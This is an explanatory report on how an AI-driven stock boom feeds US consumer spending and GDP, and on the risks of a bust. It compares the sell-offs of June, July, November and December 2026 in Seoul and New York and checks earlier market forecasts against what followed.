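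The boom in share prices had increased consumer spending, though estimates of how much also vary. Pantheon Macroeconomics calculated that households' shares in the Magnificent Seven gained $3.8 trillion in 2025 and that this raised consumer spending by 0.4%, according to Fortune (2026). That is about 2.2 cents of extra spending per dollar of gains. Three days after the second June sell-off, France's central bank published a higher estimate that covered all household wealth. *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?* (Bigot and Espic, 2026) attributed about half of the growth in US consumer spending in 2025 to rising wealth. Shares made up nearly 40% of American households' wealth, compared with 15% in France.

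Bigot and Espic found that the wealth effect had become more important since the early 1990s. In the Atlanta Federal Reserve paper *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, Mitra and Rapach (2026) also found that spending now responds more strongly to share prices. They modelled falls of 25%, 35% and 50% in the S&P 500 and projected drops in spending that were large by historical standards. The index has lost more than 25% five times since the middle of the 20th century.

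Rich households would take most of the losses. About 62% of American adults own shares in some form, but the richest 10% of households own roughly 88% of all shares and mutual funds, according to Carbonaro (2026), in *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners*. Allianz thought this made the economy more fragile, because so much spending depends on a small group. But rich people can lose a lot of money without changing how they live, so they would cut their spending by much less than other people for each dollar lost, which is why the Federal Reserve study's rate for them is so low.

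### What happens if data centre building stops

A crash could also hurt the economy by ending data centre construction, because AI companies would find it harder to raise money and have less reason to expand.

Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economist, estimated in November how much both effects mattered. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), he added the AI spending to the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model of the US economy, then added the boom in share prices.

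By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About three quarters of that went on imports, which do not add to US GDP, so the building boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%. The stock market boom added about as much again by increasing spending, which brought the total to about 0.6%. Together, the two booms lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

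In the model, if the building stopped and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Furman described this as "nothing resembling a recession", but stressed that it came from just one model. A crash in the model is also basically a boom in reverse, only faster. Real crashes may be worse, because frightened lenders can cut off credit to companies that have nothing to do with AI.

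Furman's result is much milder than Gopinath's two-point fall in growth, partly because the two assumed different crashes. Furman removed only the gains linked to AI, while Gopinath assumed a market-wide fall the size of the dot-com crash. Furman's model also includes a response by the Federal Reserve. The boom had pushed up interest rates and made houses more expensive to build, so a bust would let rates fall and help homebuilders. Gopinath warned that high government debt would limit how much the government could spend to support the economy.

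Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, also thought that share prices had supported the economy more than AI investment had. In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, he estimated that the wealth effect contributed 0.65% of GDP to growth and investment contributed 0.35%, though he called these estimates aggressive.

Others expected more harm from a halt in building. Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026) cites a late November Wall Street Journal report that many people thought a large drop in AI investment could cripple growth even without a crash in share prices, and that the size of the damage was still being debated.

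After 2005, US homebuilding fell from 6.7% of GDP to 2.4% in five years, according to CEPR, a Washington think tank that considers the AI bubble arguably larger relative to the economy than the housing bubble was. By comparison, all spending on data centres and their equipment was only about 2.5% of GDP in 2026. If three quarters of that went on imports, a complete stop would directly reduce GDP by about 0.6%. Much of the remaining loss would fall on the places that make the equipment, such as Taiwan and South Korea.

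The risk will grow if the spending does. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that it will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). That averages 3.6% of US GDP a year, which is larger relative to the economy than the railway, highway or telecom booms. The economy would also have less investment in other areas to fall back on in a crash. Furman found that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres had dropped from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

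### Foreign owners of US shares

Gopinath expected foreigners to lose more than $15 trillion in a dot-com-sized crash, or about 20% of the rest of the world's GDP. They lost around $2 trillion in the dot-com crash, or $4 trillion in today's money, which was less than 10% of the rest of the world's GDP at the time. Finviz reported that she repeated the comparison in February 2026.

Her figure looks high. A chart in Cembalest's review shows that foreigners held roughly $20 trillion of US shares early in 2026, so prices would have to fall by about three quarters for them to lose $15 trillion. The S&P 500 lost about half its value in the dot-com crash. She may have counted other investments, such as US businesses that foreign companies own outright. If share prices halved, foreigners would lose about $10 trillion, still far more than they lost in the dot-com crash.

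The exchange rate could make foreign investors' losses larger or smaller. In past crises the dollar usually rose as frightened investors bought it, which partly offset foreigners' losses on US shares. If a European owns $100 of US shares that fall to $50, but the dollar gains 10% against the euro, the loss in euros is 45% instead of 50%. Gopinath doubted that the dollar would rise in another crisis, because it had weakened in 2025 and foreign investors were increasingly protecting themselves against further falls in its value.

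Her view gained some support in the spring of 2025, when US shares, government bonds and the dollar all fell together, which Cembalest says had last happened in 1982. But the dollar then steadied, and in June 2026 it was only about 1% lower than in May 2025. Cembalest also found little sign that foreign investors were losing interest in US shares. The dollar might therefore still protect them in a crash, although this is less certain if the crash begins with doubts about American companies.

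### Lenders and the comparison with 2008

The fall in house prices after 2006 did so much damage largely because banks had lent heavily against houses and had borrowed most of the money they lent. Moderate losses on mortgages were enough to ruin some of them. Most shareholders have not borrowed to buy their shares, so if the shares halve in value, they become poorer but do not default on loans and cause banks to fail.

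The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark global recession* called it unlikely, at least for now, that a stock market crash would cause a broad financial crisis. In a separate briefing, Bivens found little evidence that AI financing was fragile, and the largest hyperscalers could repay their debts with income from their other businesses.

This argument is weaker for the rest of the industry. Cembalest estimated that commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic made up around half of the $2 trillion of orders that the large cloud companies had reported. OpenAI expected to spend more cash than it brought in until 2029 or 2030, and Anthropic until 2028. Until then, both needed investors to keep funding them. If a crash made investors stop, the labs might be unable to pay for computing they had already ordered, and lenders who had financed the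 data centres could lose some of their money.

It is hard to tell who those lenders are and how much they could lose. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) reports Van Nieuwerburgh's finding that companies were increasingly paying for data centres with forms of debt that hide the real risk. For example, a separate company can own the building and borrow against the rent, so the loan does not appear as debt in the accounts of the AI company that uses the building. Open Markets Institute's *Brace for Impact*, written with Americans for Financial Reform, warned in October that weaknesses in the financial system could turn an AI crash into the next financial crisis. Mortgage losses also looked manageable in early 2007, partly because few people knew which banks held them.

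## July and November 2026: two later falls compared with June's

AI shares had two larger falls after June's. In July the KOSPI had its worst month since the global financial crisis, as investors sold chip shares that many of them had bought with borrowed money. In November the Nasdaq lost 5.3% in a day, and all three main US indexes closed more than 10% below their record highs. Chipmakers were still reporting excellent profits during both falls.

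### Samsung's 19-fold profit and the fall of 7 July

On Tuesday 7 July Samsung forecast a second-quarter operating profit 19 times that of a year earlier, but its shares fell nearly 7%. The KOSPI was down 8.03% when the Korea Exchange halted trading, according to Business Today's *KOSPI Plunges 8%, Trading Halted As AI Chip Sell-Off Deepens*. It closed 4.91% lower, according to Financial News' *Broken KOSPI hits 32nd sidecar and 6th circuit breaker* (2026).

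Investors had known about the memory shortage for months, and Samsung's shares had already more than doubled in 2026. *Global AI Stocks Tumble as Samsung Electronics Results Prompt Tech Pullback* (Stonor, 2026) quotes the Swissquote analyst Ipek Ozkardeskaya, who thought the reaction was typical of a late bull market, "when expectations begin to outrun fundamentals". Buyers of Korean chip shares also already assumed that profits would shrink once the shortage ended, and one record quarter did little to change that view.

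The selling spread to Europe, where ASML fell 5.5%. Some of the losses in Seoul were unrelated to chips. The shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean was down 24% when trading stopped, because Canada had chosen German submarines over South Korean ones.

Kwon (2026) reported that the KOSPI fell another 8.95% on Monday 13 July, closing at 6,806.93. SK Hynix fell 15% that day, which INDmoney, a broker's blog, links to a Korean securities firm's forecast that the chipmaker's quarterly profit would be 8% below the average estimate. The firm expected slower growth in HBM4 and lower DRAM prices. As with Broadcom in June, the shares fell by much more than one quarter's shortfall could justify.

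### CXMT and the fall of 28 July

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese maker of DRAM, began trading in Shanghai on Monday 27 July. Its shares rose 470% on the first day, making it China's most valuable listed company, according to Kollmann's *Micron, Nvidia, AMD on Watch as Asia’s Chip Selloff Sends Warning* (2026). The next day the KOSPI lost 10.84%, slightly more than on 23 June. SK Hynix fell 14.65% and Samsung 13.39%, according to The Korea Times' *'Black Tuesday'* (2026).

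A new competitor with plenty of money could build factories and end the memory shortage sooner. Edaily also mentions news that China had begun developing its own machines for printing circuits onto chips, which would make Chinese factories less dependent on imported equipment.

But CXMT's share price is weak evidence of a coming glut, because investors who expected memory prices to collapse would be unlikely to pay nearly six times the offer price for another memory maker. Investors may have expected CXMT to take customers from Samsung and SK Hynix, or they may have sold Korean shares to buy Chinese ones. Financial News (2026) reported that KB Kookmin Bank thought the listing had drawn money away from Seoul.

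Another worry was that AI companies were paying for their own sales. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a customer that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue, but no outside customer has paid for any AI. An analyst cited by Financial News (2026) thought this worry had helped push down Nvidia's shares, which fell 5% on Monday 27 July. It resembles Benjamin Horne's objection that investors were covering part of the cost of AI services.

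### How investors unwound their borrowed positions

Forced sales in June were small compared with the falls, but the July losses were large enough to ruin many people who had borrowed to buy shares. Kollmann quotes an estimate by David Morrison of the brokerage Trade Nation that SK Hynix had lost 47% since the end of June. Reported closing prices imply a loss of about 41% by 28 July and 50% by 30 July. In the earlier example of an investor who bought 10 million won of SK Hynix shares with a loan of 6 million, a 50% loss would leave the shares worth less than the loan, though the broker would have stepped in well before that.

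Margin loans fell to 27.4 trillion won by August, the lowest level of 2026, according to AskFuzz, which publishes automated summaries. They had been 37.8 trillion won in mid-June. The fall reversed nearly all of the year's increase, though some investors will have repaid their loans by choice.

The funds that doubled the daily moves of single shares did badly even when prices recovered. SK Hynix fell 14.65% on 28 July and about 15% more over the next two days, then rose 29.95% on 31 July. If the middle two falls were equal, the results over the four days were:

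Share: 0.854 × 0.924 × 0.924 × 1.300 ≈ 0.95

Fund: 0.707 × 0.848 × 0.848 × 1.599 ≈ 0.81

The share lost about 5% and the fund about 19%. The fund lost more because it cuts its exposure after each fall, so it has less money in the share when the price recovers.

Foreign investors sold a net 4.98 trillion won of KOSPI shares on 28 July, while Korean individuals and institutions were net buyers. The net figure for individuals hides forced sales by some of them, because others bought even more. Some of the foreign sellers were probably hedge funds trading with borrowed money. *KOSPI rockets 18% in record-breaking rally* (Lee, 2026) reported an estimate by Mixo Das of JPMorgan that hedge funds had reduced their leverage by about 90% by 31 July.

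On 30 July the KOSPI closed near 5,594, 39% below its record of 22 June. The next day it rose 17.91%, its largest gain ever. Lee attributes the rise partly to strong cloud results from Microsoft and Amazon, and partly to news that SK Group's chairman had bought SK Hynix shares. Leveraged funds probably added to the rise, since a fund that doubles SK Hynix's moves had to add exposure worth about 60% of its assets that day.

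The KOSPI lost 22% over the month, and trading stopped four times. Individuals sold a record amount of shares as prices rebounded. Shiller's account of bubbles emphasizes the stories investors tell one another, and in Seoul those stories had changed. *Crushed by Kospi rout, angry Koreans rip Lee* (Lee and Cha, 2026) quotes Kim Han-kyung, who had first bought Korean shares in May, as saying, "I got completely swept up in the frenzy." Kim had resolved never to invest there again.

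The KOSPI recovered slowly. It closed at 6,995.39 on 7 September, still 23% below its June record, according to Financial News' *KOSPI Smiles Broadly for the First Time in a While* (2026). US indexes did better, with the Dow setting a record on 5 August and the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 on 6 October, according to KSL's *Nasdaq wipes out gains for the year as Anthropic IPO fails*. The Nasdaq's October record was only about 2% above its 2 June close.

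### Anthropic's offering and the fall of 20 November

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* that Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each, raising $81.34 billion at a valuation of $1.414 trillion. The IPO was the largest on record, ahead of SpaceX's in June, though Anthropic sold less than 6% of the company. The shares opened at $111.50 on Thursday 19 November and closed 17% above the offer price, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026). On Friday they fell about 9%, to just under $89. Investors who bought at the offer price were still slightly ahead, but those who bought at Thursday's open had lost about a fifth of their money.

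The rest of the market was already falling. On Friday 20 November, the Nasdaq lost 5.28% to close at 22,617.73, the S&P 500 lost 3.70% and the Dow lost 1.93% (Mazzola, 2026, *November Nightmare on Wall Street*). The losses put the S&P 500 and the Dow in a correction, which the Nasdaq had entered earlier in the month. The Nasdaq was 18% below its October record and had lost all its gains for the year. The chip index fell 10.73%, slightly more than on 5 June (이, 2026, *뉴욕증시, 나스닥 5.3% 폭락...기술주 매도세 극심*).

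Selling also spread well beyond technology. At 12:59 p.m. the independent analyst Luke Lango wrote that money was "leaving tech, not the market", because the Dow was up, but by the close only one of the S&P 500's 11 sectors had gained. Bloomberg Television reported during the session that about 900 of the 1,000 largest US companies were on course to fall, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. stocks sell off as Anthropic IPO fails to ease investor concerns* (2026).

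### Rates, financing and company news

Expectations of higher interest rates explain Thursday's fall better than Friday's. On Wednesday the Fed had published minutes showing that almost all its officials favoured another rise, probably in December. All 11 sectors fell on Thursday, and the Dow lost 2.2%, about as much as the Nasdaq. That is roughly what one would expect if investors feared higher rates across the economy. On Friday, though, the ten-year bond yield fell by 0.14 percentage points to 4.91%, which on its own should have raised share prices. Investors were buying bonds for safety while they sold chip shares.

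Higher borrowing costs for AI companies are a more convincing cause. Lichtenberg reported that SpaceX had to offer a yield of 8.3% to sell $32 billion of debt. In the earlier example of a $10 billion loan for chips that bring in $2.4 billion a year, the yearly payment rises from $2.31 billion at 5% interest to $2.52 billion at 8.3%, so the project loses money. Amazon could still borrow at a much lower rate, but CoreWeave and other companies that rent out AI chips had weaker credit. CoreWeave's shares fell 12% on Friday, to slightly below their price when the company went public in March 2025.

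Investors also had reason to expect fewer data centres. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) noted that voters in the November midterm elections had strongly supported bans on new ones. *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital, had lowered his spending expectations in the previous month or two. Ellerbroek also pointed out that investors had to sell something to buy Anthropic's shares. The $81 billion was only about 0.1% of the value of the US market, so these sales can't have caused much of the fall.

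Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after revelations about extramarital affairs, including one with a woman suspected of spying for China, according to The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026). The S&P 500's seven-day losing streak began the same day. US authorities were also investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that dealt with Nvidia, had shipped restricted chips to China, according to AFP's *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026). Nvidia reported strong results that week and raised its revenue forecast, but its shares fell 14% on Friday. News that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining its accounts came late that day, so it probably explains little of the fall.

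AMD's shares fell 7.7% on Thursday after the investigative outlet Hunterbrook announced that its affiliated fund was betting against them. They fell another 13.3% on Friday. Investors worried about AMD's links to blacklisted Chinese companies and about tighter limits on chip exports.

### The rebound of 23 November

Nvidia reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November, after President Trump had pressed its board to do so. Its shares rose 31.5%, the chip index 14% and the Nasdaq 6.5%. The rebound gives some idea of how much of the previous week's fall was due to Huang's departure. Nvidia had lost 22.7% that week:

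0.773 × 1.315 ≈ 1.02

Nvidia was therefore slightly above its level of a week earlier. But the Associated Press article *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026) reports that US shares as a whole had recovered only a little over half of their loss. Futures had pointed to a rise even before the announcement. Huang's return seems to explain most of Nvidia's rebound but does not account for the rest of the market's losses. His departure also does not explain all of Nvidia's earlier fall. Even after Monday's gain, its shares were 31% below their record of 6 October, which was set about a month before the scandal.

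By 1 December the Nasdaq had risen to 24,800.05, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). That was almost 10% above its 20 November low but 10% below the record.

### A weak jobs report and another fall

On Friday 4 December the Nasdaq fell 2.37% to 24,186.78 and the S&P 500 fell 1.47% to 7,297.07, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). AI shares fell, as they had on 5 June, although this time the jobs report was weak instead of strong and bond yields fell instead of rising. The ten-year yield dropped from 5.07% just before the report to 5.01%.

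Bad news about AI also came out on both days. OpenAI had ended November with revenue of about $50 billion a year, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target. Nvidia fell 7.8% after the news outlet Semafor reported that the company was likely to miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. Oracle, which depends on OpenAI for over half of its order backlog, fell to its lowest price in more than three years.

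The timing suggests that the OpenAI news mattered more than the jobs report. Shares in SoftBank, an OpenAI investor, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in Tokyo after the news, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Tokyo's market closes about seven hours before the US government publishes its jobs figures, so the shares fell before the report came out.

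Interest rates probably did affect other shares. The Russell 2000 index of smaller companies lost 3.5% on 5 June, when yields rose, but only about 0.4% on 4 December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026). Homebuilders' shares rose. Rates may have affected AI shares too, which might have fallen further without the weak jobs report, but in that case something else was the main reason they fell.

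### The five falls compared

| Date | Reported triggers | Size | Breadth | Other markets | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Broadcom's forecast, strong jobs report | Nasdaq −4.2%, chip index −10.3% | S&P 500 companies almost evenly split | KOSPI −8.3% on 8 June | Chip index at a record by 22 June, Nasdaq by 6 October at the latest |
| 23 June | Doubts about demand for AI memory, crowded positions | KOSPI −10.0%, chip index −7.9% | About 51% of US shares rose | Japan −3.6%, Europe −0.7% | KOSPI still 23% lower on 7 September |
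| 28 July | CXMT's listing, doubts about AI financing, borrowed positions | KOSPI −10.8% | Kosdaq also fell 7.7% | US chip index −2.2% the night before | By 31 August at the latest |
| 20 November | AI financing, news at Nvidia and AMD, expected rate rises | Nasdaq −5.3%, chip index −10.7% | About 90% of large US companies falling during the day | Taiwan −5.7%, Japan and South Korea about −5% | One trading day |
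| 4 December | OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia's late accounts | Nasdaq −2.4% | More S&P 500 companies rose than fell | London +0.9%, Asian markets fell | Too early to tell |

The recovery column shows how long an index took to return to its level just before that day's fall. This makes November look milder than it was, because the Nasdaq had been falling for six weeks before 20 November. It regained that day's loss on the next trading day, but on 4 December it was still 12% below its October record.

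Chip shares fell by about the same amount on 5 June and 20 November, but the S&P 500 lost more in November because other companies' shares fell too. Taiwan's market, which had barely moved on 23 June, fell 5.7% on 20 November and had its worst week since 1997. In June investors had mostly sold shares in memory makers, but in November they also sold shares in Nvidia, whose processors are made by Taiwan's largest company.

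### Checking the June forecasts

The easiest forecasts to check are those with a number or a date.

| Forecast | What had happened by 4 December | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Krinsky of BTIG: chip shares will lose another 10% to 15% after 23 June | The chip index lost about 16% by the end of July | Borne out |
| Futures traders: the Fed will probably raise rates by December | It did so in September | Borne out |
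| Bank of America, in early July: the market will lose much of the year's gains | The Nasdaq had lost them all by 20 November, then recovered to a gain of about 4% | Borne out for the Nasdaq, briefly |
| Deutsche Bank: the S&P 500 will end the year at 8,000 | It peaked at about 7,820 and stood at 7,297 | Needs a gain of almost 10% in four weeks |
| Goldman Sachs: the S&P 500 will reach 8,300 within 12 months | The same | Untested until mid-2027 |
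| Capital Economics: the AI bubble will burst in 2027 | | Untested |

Huang and Mike Wilson of Morgan Stanley had been upbeat about the fall of 5 June, and whether they were right depends on the date used to judge them. An investor who bought the Nasdaq at that day's close was up about 7% by 6 October but down 6% by 4 December.

The warnings about crowded positions proved largely accurate. On 23 June Jack Janasiewicz of Natixis had feared "a nasty unwind", which fairly describes Seoul in July. South Korea's central bank had warned that forced sales could coincide with selling by foreigners and institutions. On 28 July foreigners sold heavily but institutions bought, so only part of that scenario occurred, yet the index still lost more than a tenth of its value. The fall in Seoul also gives some support to Ray Dalio's view that bubbles burst when investors need cash. The evidence from New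 York is weaker, because although gold and copper fell on 20 November, as if investors were raising cash, government bonds rose.

Fear of higher interest rates was a worse explanation for sudden falls, since AI shares dropped sharply on 20 November and 4 December while yields were falling. It better explained price changes over a longer period. Between 5 June and 4 December the ten-year yield rose by about half a percentage point and the S&P 500 lost 1%, even though its companies' summer profits were on course to be almost 33% higher than a year before. Investors were evidently paying less for each dollar of profit, as the price formula predicts when the discount rate rises. They could also have lost some confidence in future growth.

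Profits were strong in 2026, as the optimists had expected, but they did not protect share prices, at least over a few months. Samsung's shares fell after it forecast a 19-fold increase in profit, and Nvidia lost almost half its value between 6 October and 20 November while demand for its chips kept growing. Owen Lamont had mainly doubted forecasts for the next three to five years, and those have not yet been tested.

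Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs had preferred hyperscalers' shares to chipmakers'. Nvidia's fall supports that preference, but Oracle's fall to its lowest price in more than three years does not. His larger argument was that hyperscalers would have to make money from AI or buy fewer chips. Neither had clearly happened, and the four largest planned to spend more in 2027. OpenAI's flat revenue was the first strong sign of trouble among the hyperscalers' most important customers. But demand for AI may still have been growing, because customers were unimpressed by OpenAI's latest model and may have gone to its competitors.

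The forecast of a last steep surge before the bubble burst had not come true by December. The Nasdaq gained 30% in about two months before June, but only 2% over the next four months. GMO expected such a slowdown near the top of a bubble, along with a collapse in the most speculative shares. Bloom Energy, which sells fuel cells for data centres, was down 58% from its June peak by 20 November. GMO had also expected high-quality shares to do much better than the rest. The fall in Nvidia's shares did not fit that well, since it was one of the most profitable companies in the world.

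Anthropic's share offering partly tested Lamont's view that new shares help to end bubbles. Buyers paid a record sum for the shares, and AI shares plunged the next day, but investors had many other reasons to sell. In November Lamont had also wanted to see a successful Anthropic offering before being certain of a bubble. The company raised the money easily, but the quick fall in its shares suggests that buyers were less excited than they would have been in 1999.

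Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School had warned that a fall in the largest companies would hurt the whole market, as happened on 20 November. But on 4 December Nvidia fell almost 8% while most companies in the S&P 500 rose, so large falls in the biggest companies do not always spread.

The warnings of record losses to households and the economy remain mostly untested. Nvidia alone had lost more than $2.5 trillion of market value by 20 November, and in that month's University of Michigan survey, people with the most money in shares said their finances had worsened. But overall consumer sentiment improved in early December, and unemployment was 4%. People usually take months to adjust their spending after losing wealth, and by early December they had already regained part of it.

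US chip shares had not clearly crashed either, by Greenwood and colleagues' standard of a 40% fall. SK Hynix fell by more than half between 22 June and 30 July, Nvidia fell by almost half in the autumn, and the KOSPI came within two percentage points of a 40% fall in July. But the study examined industries, not single companies or national indices. Its two-year window for a crash in chip shares runs until at least late 2027.
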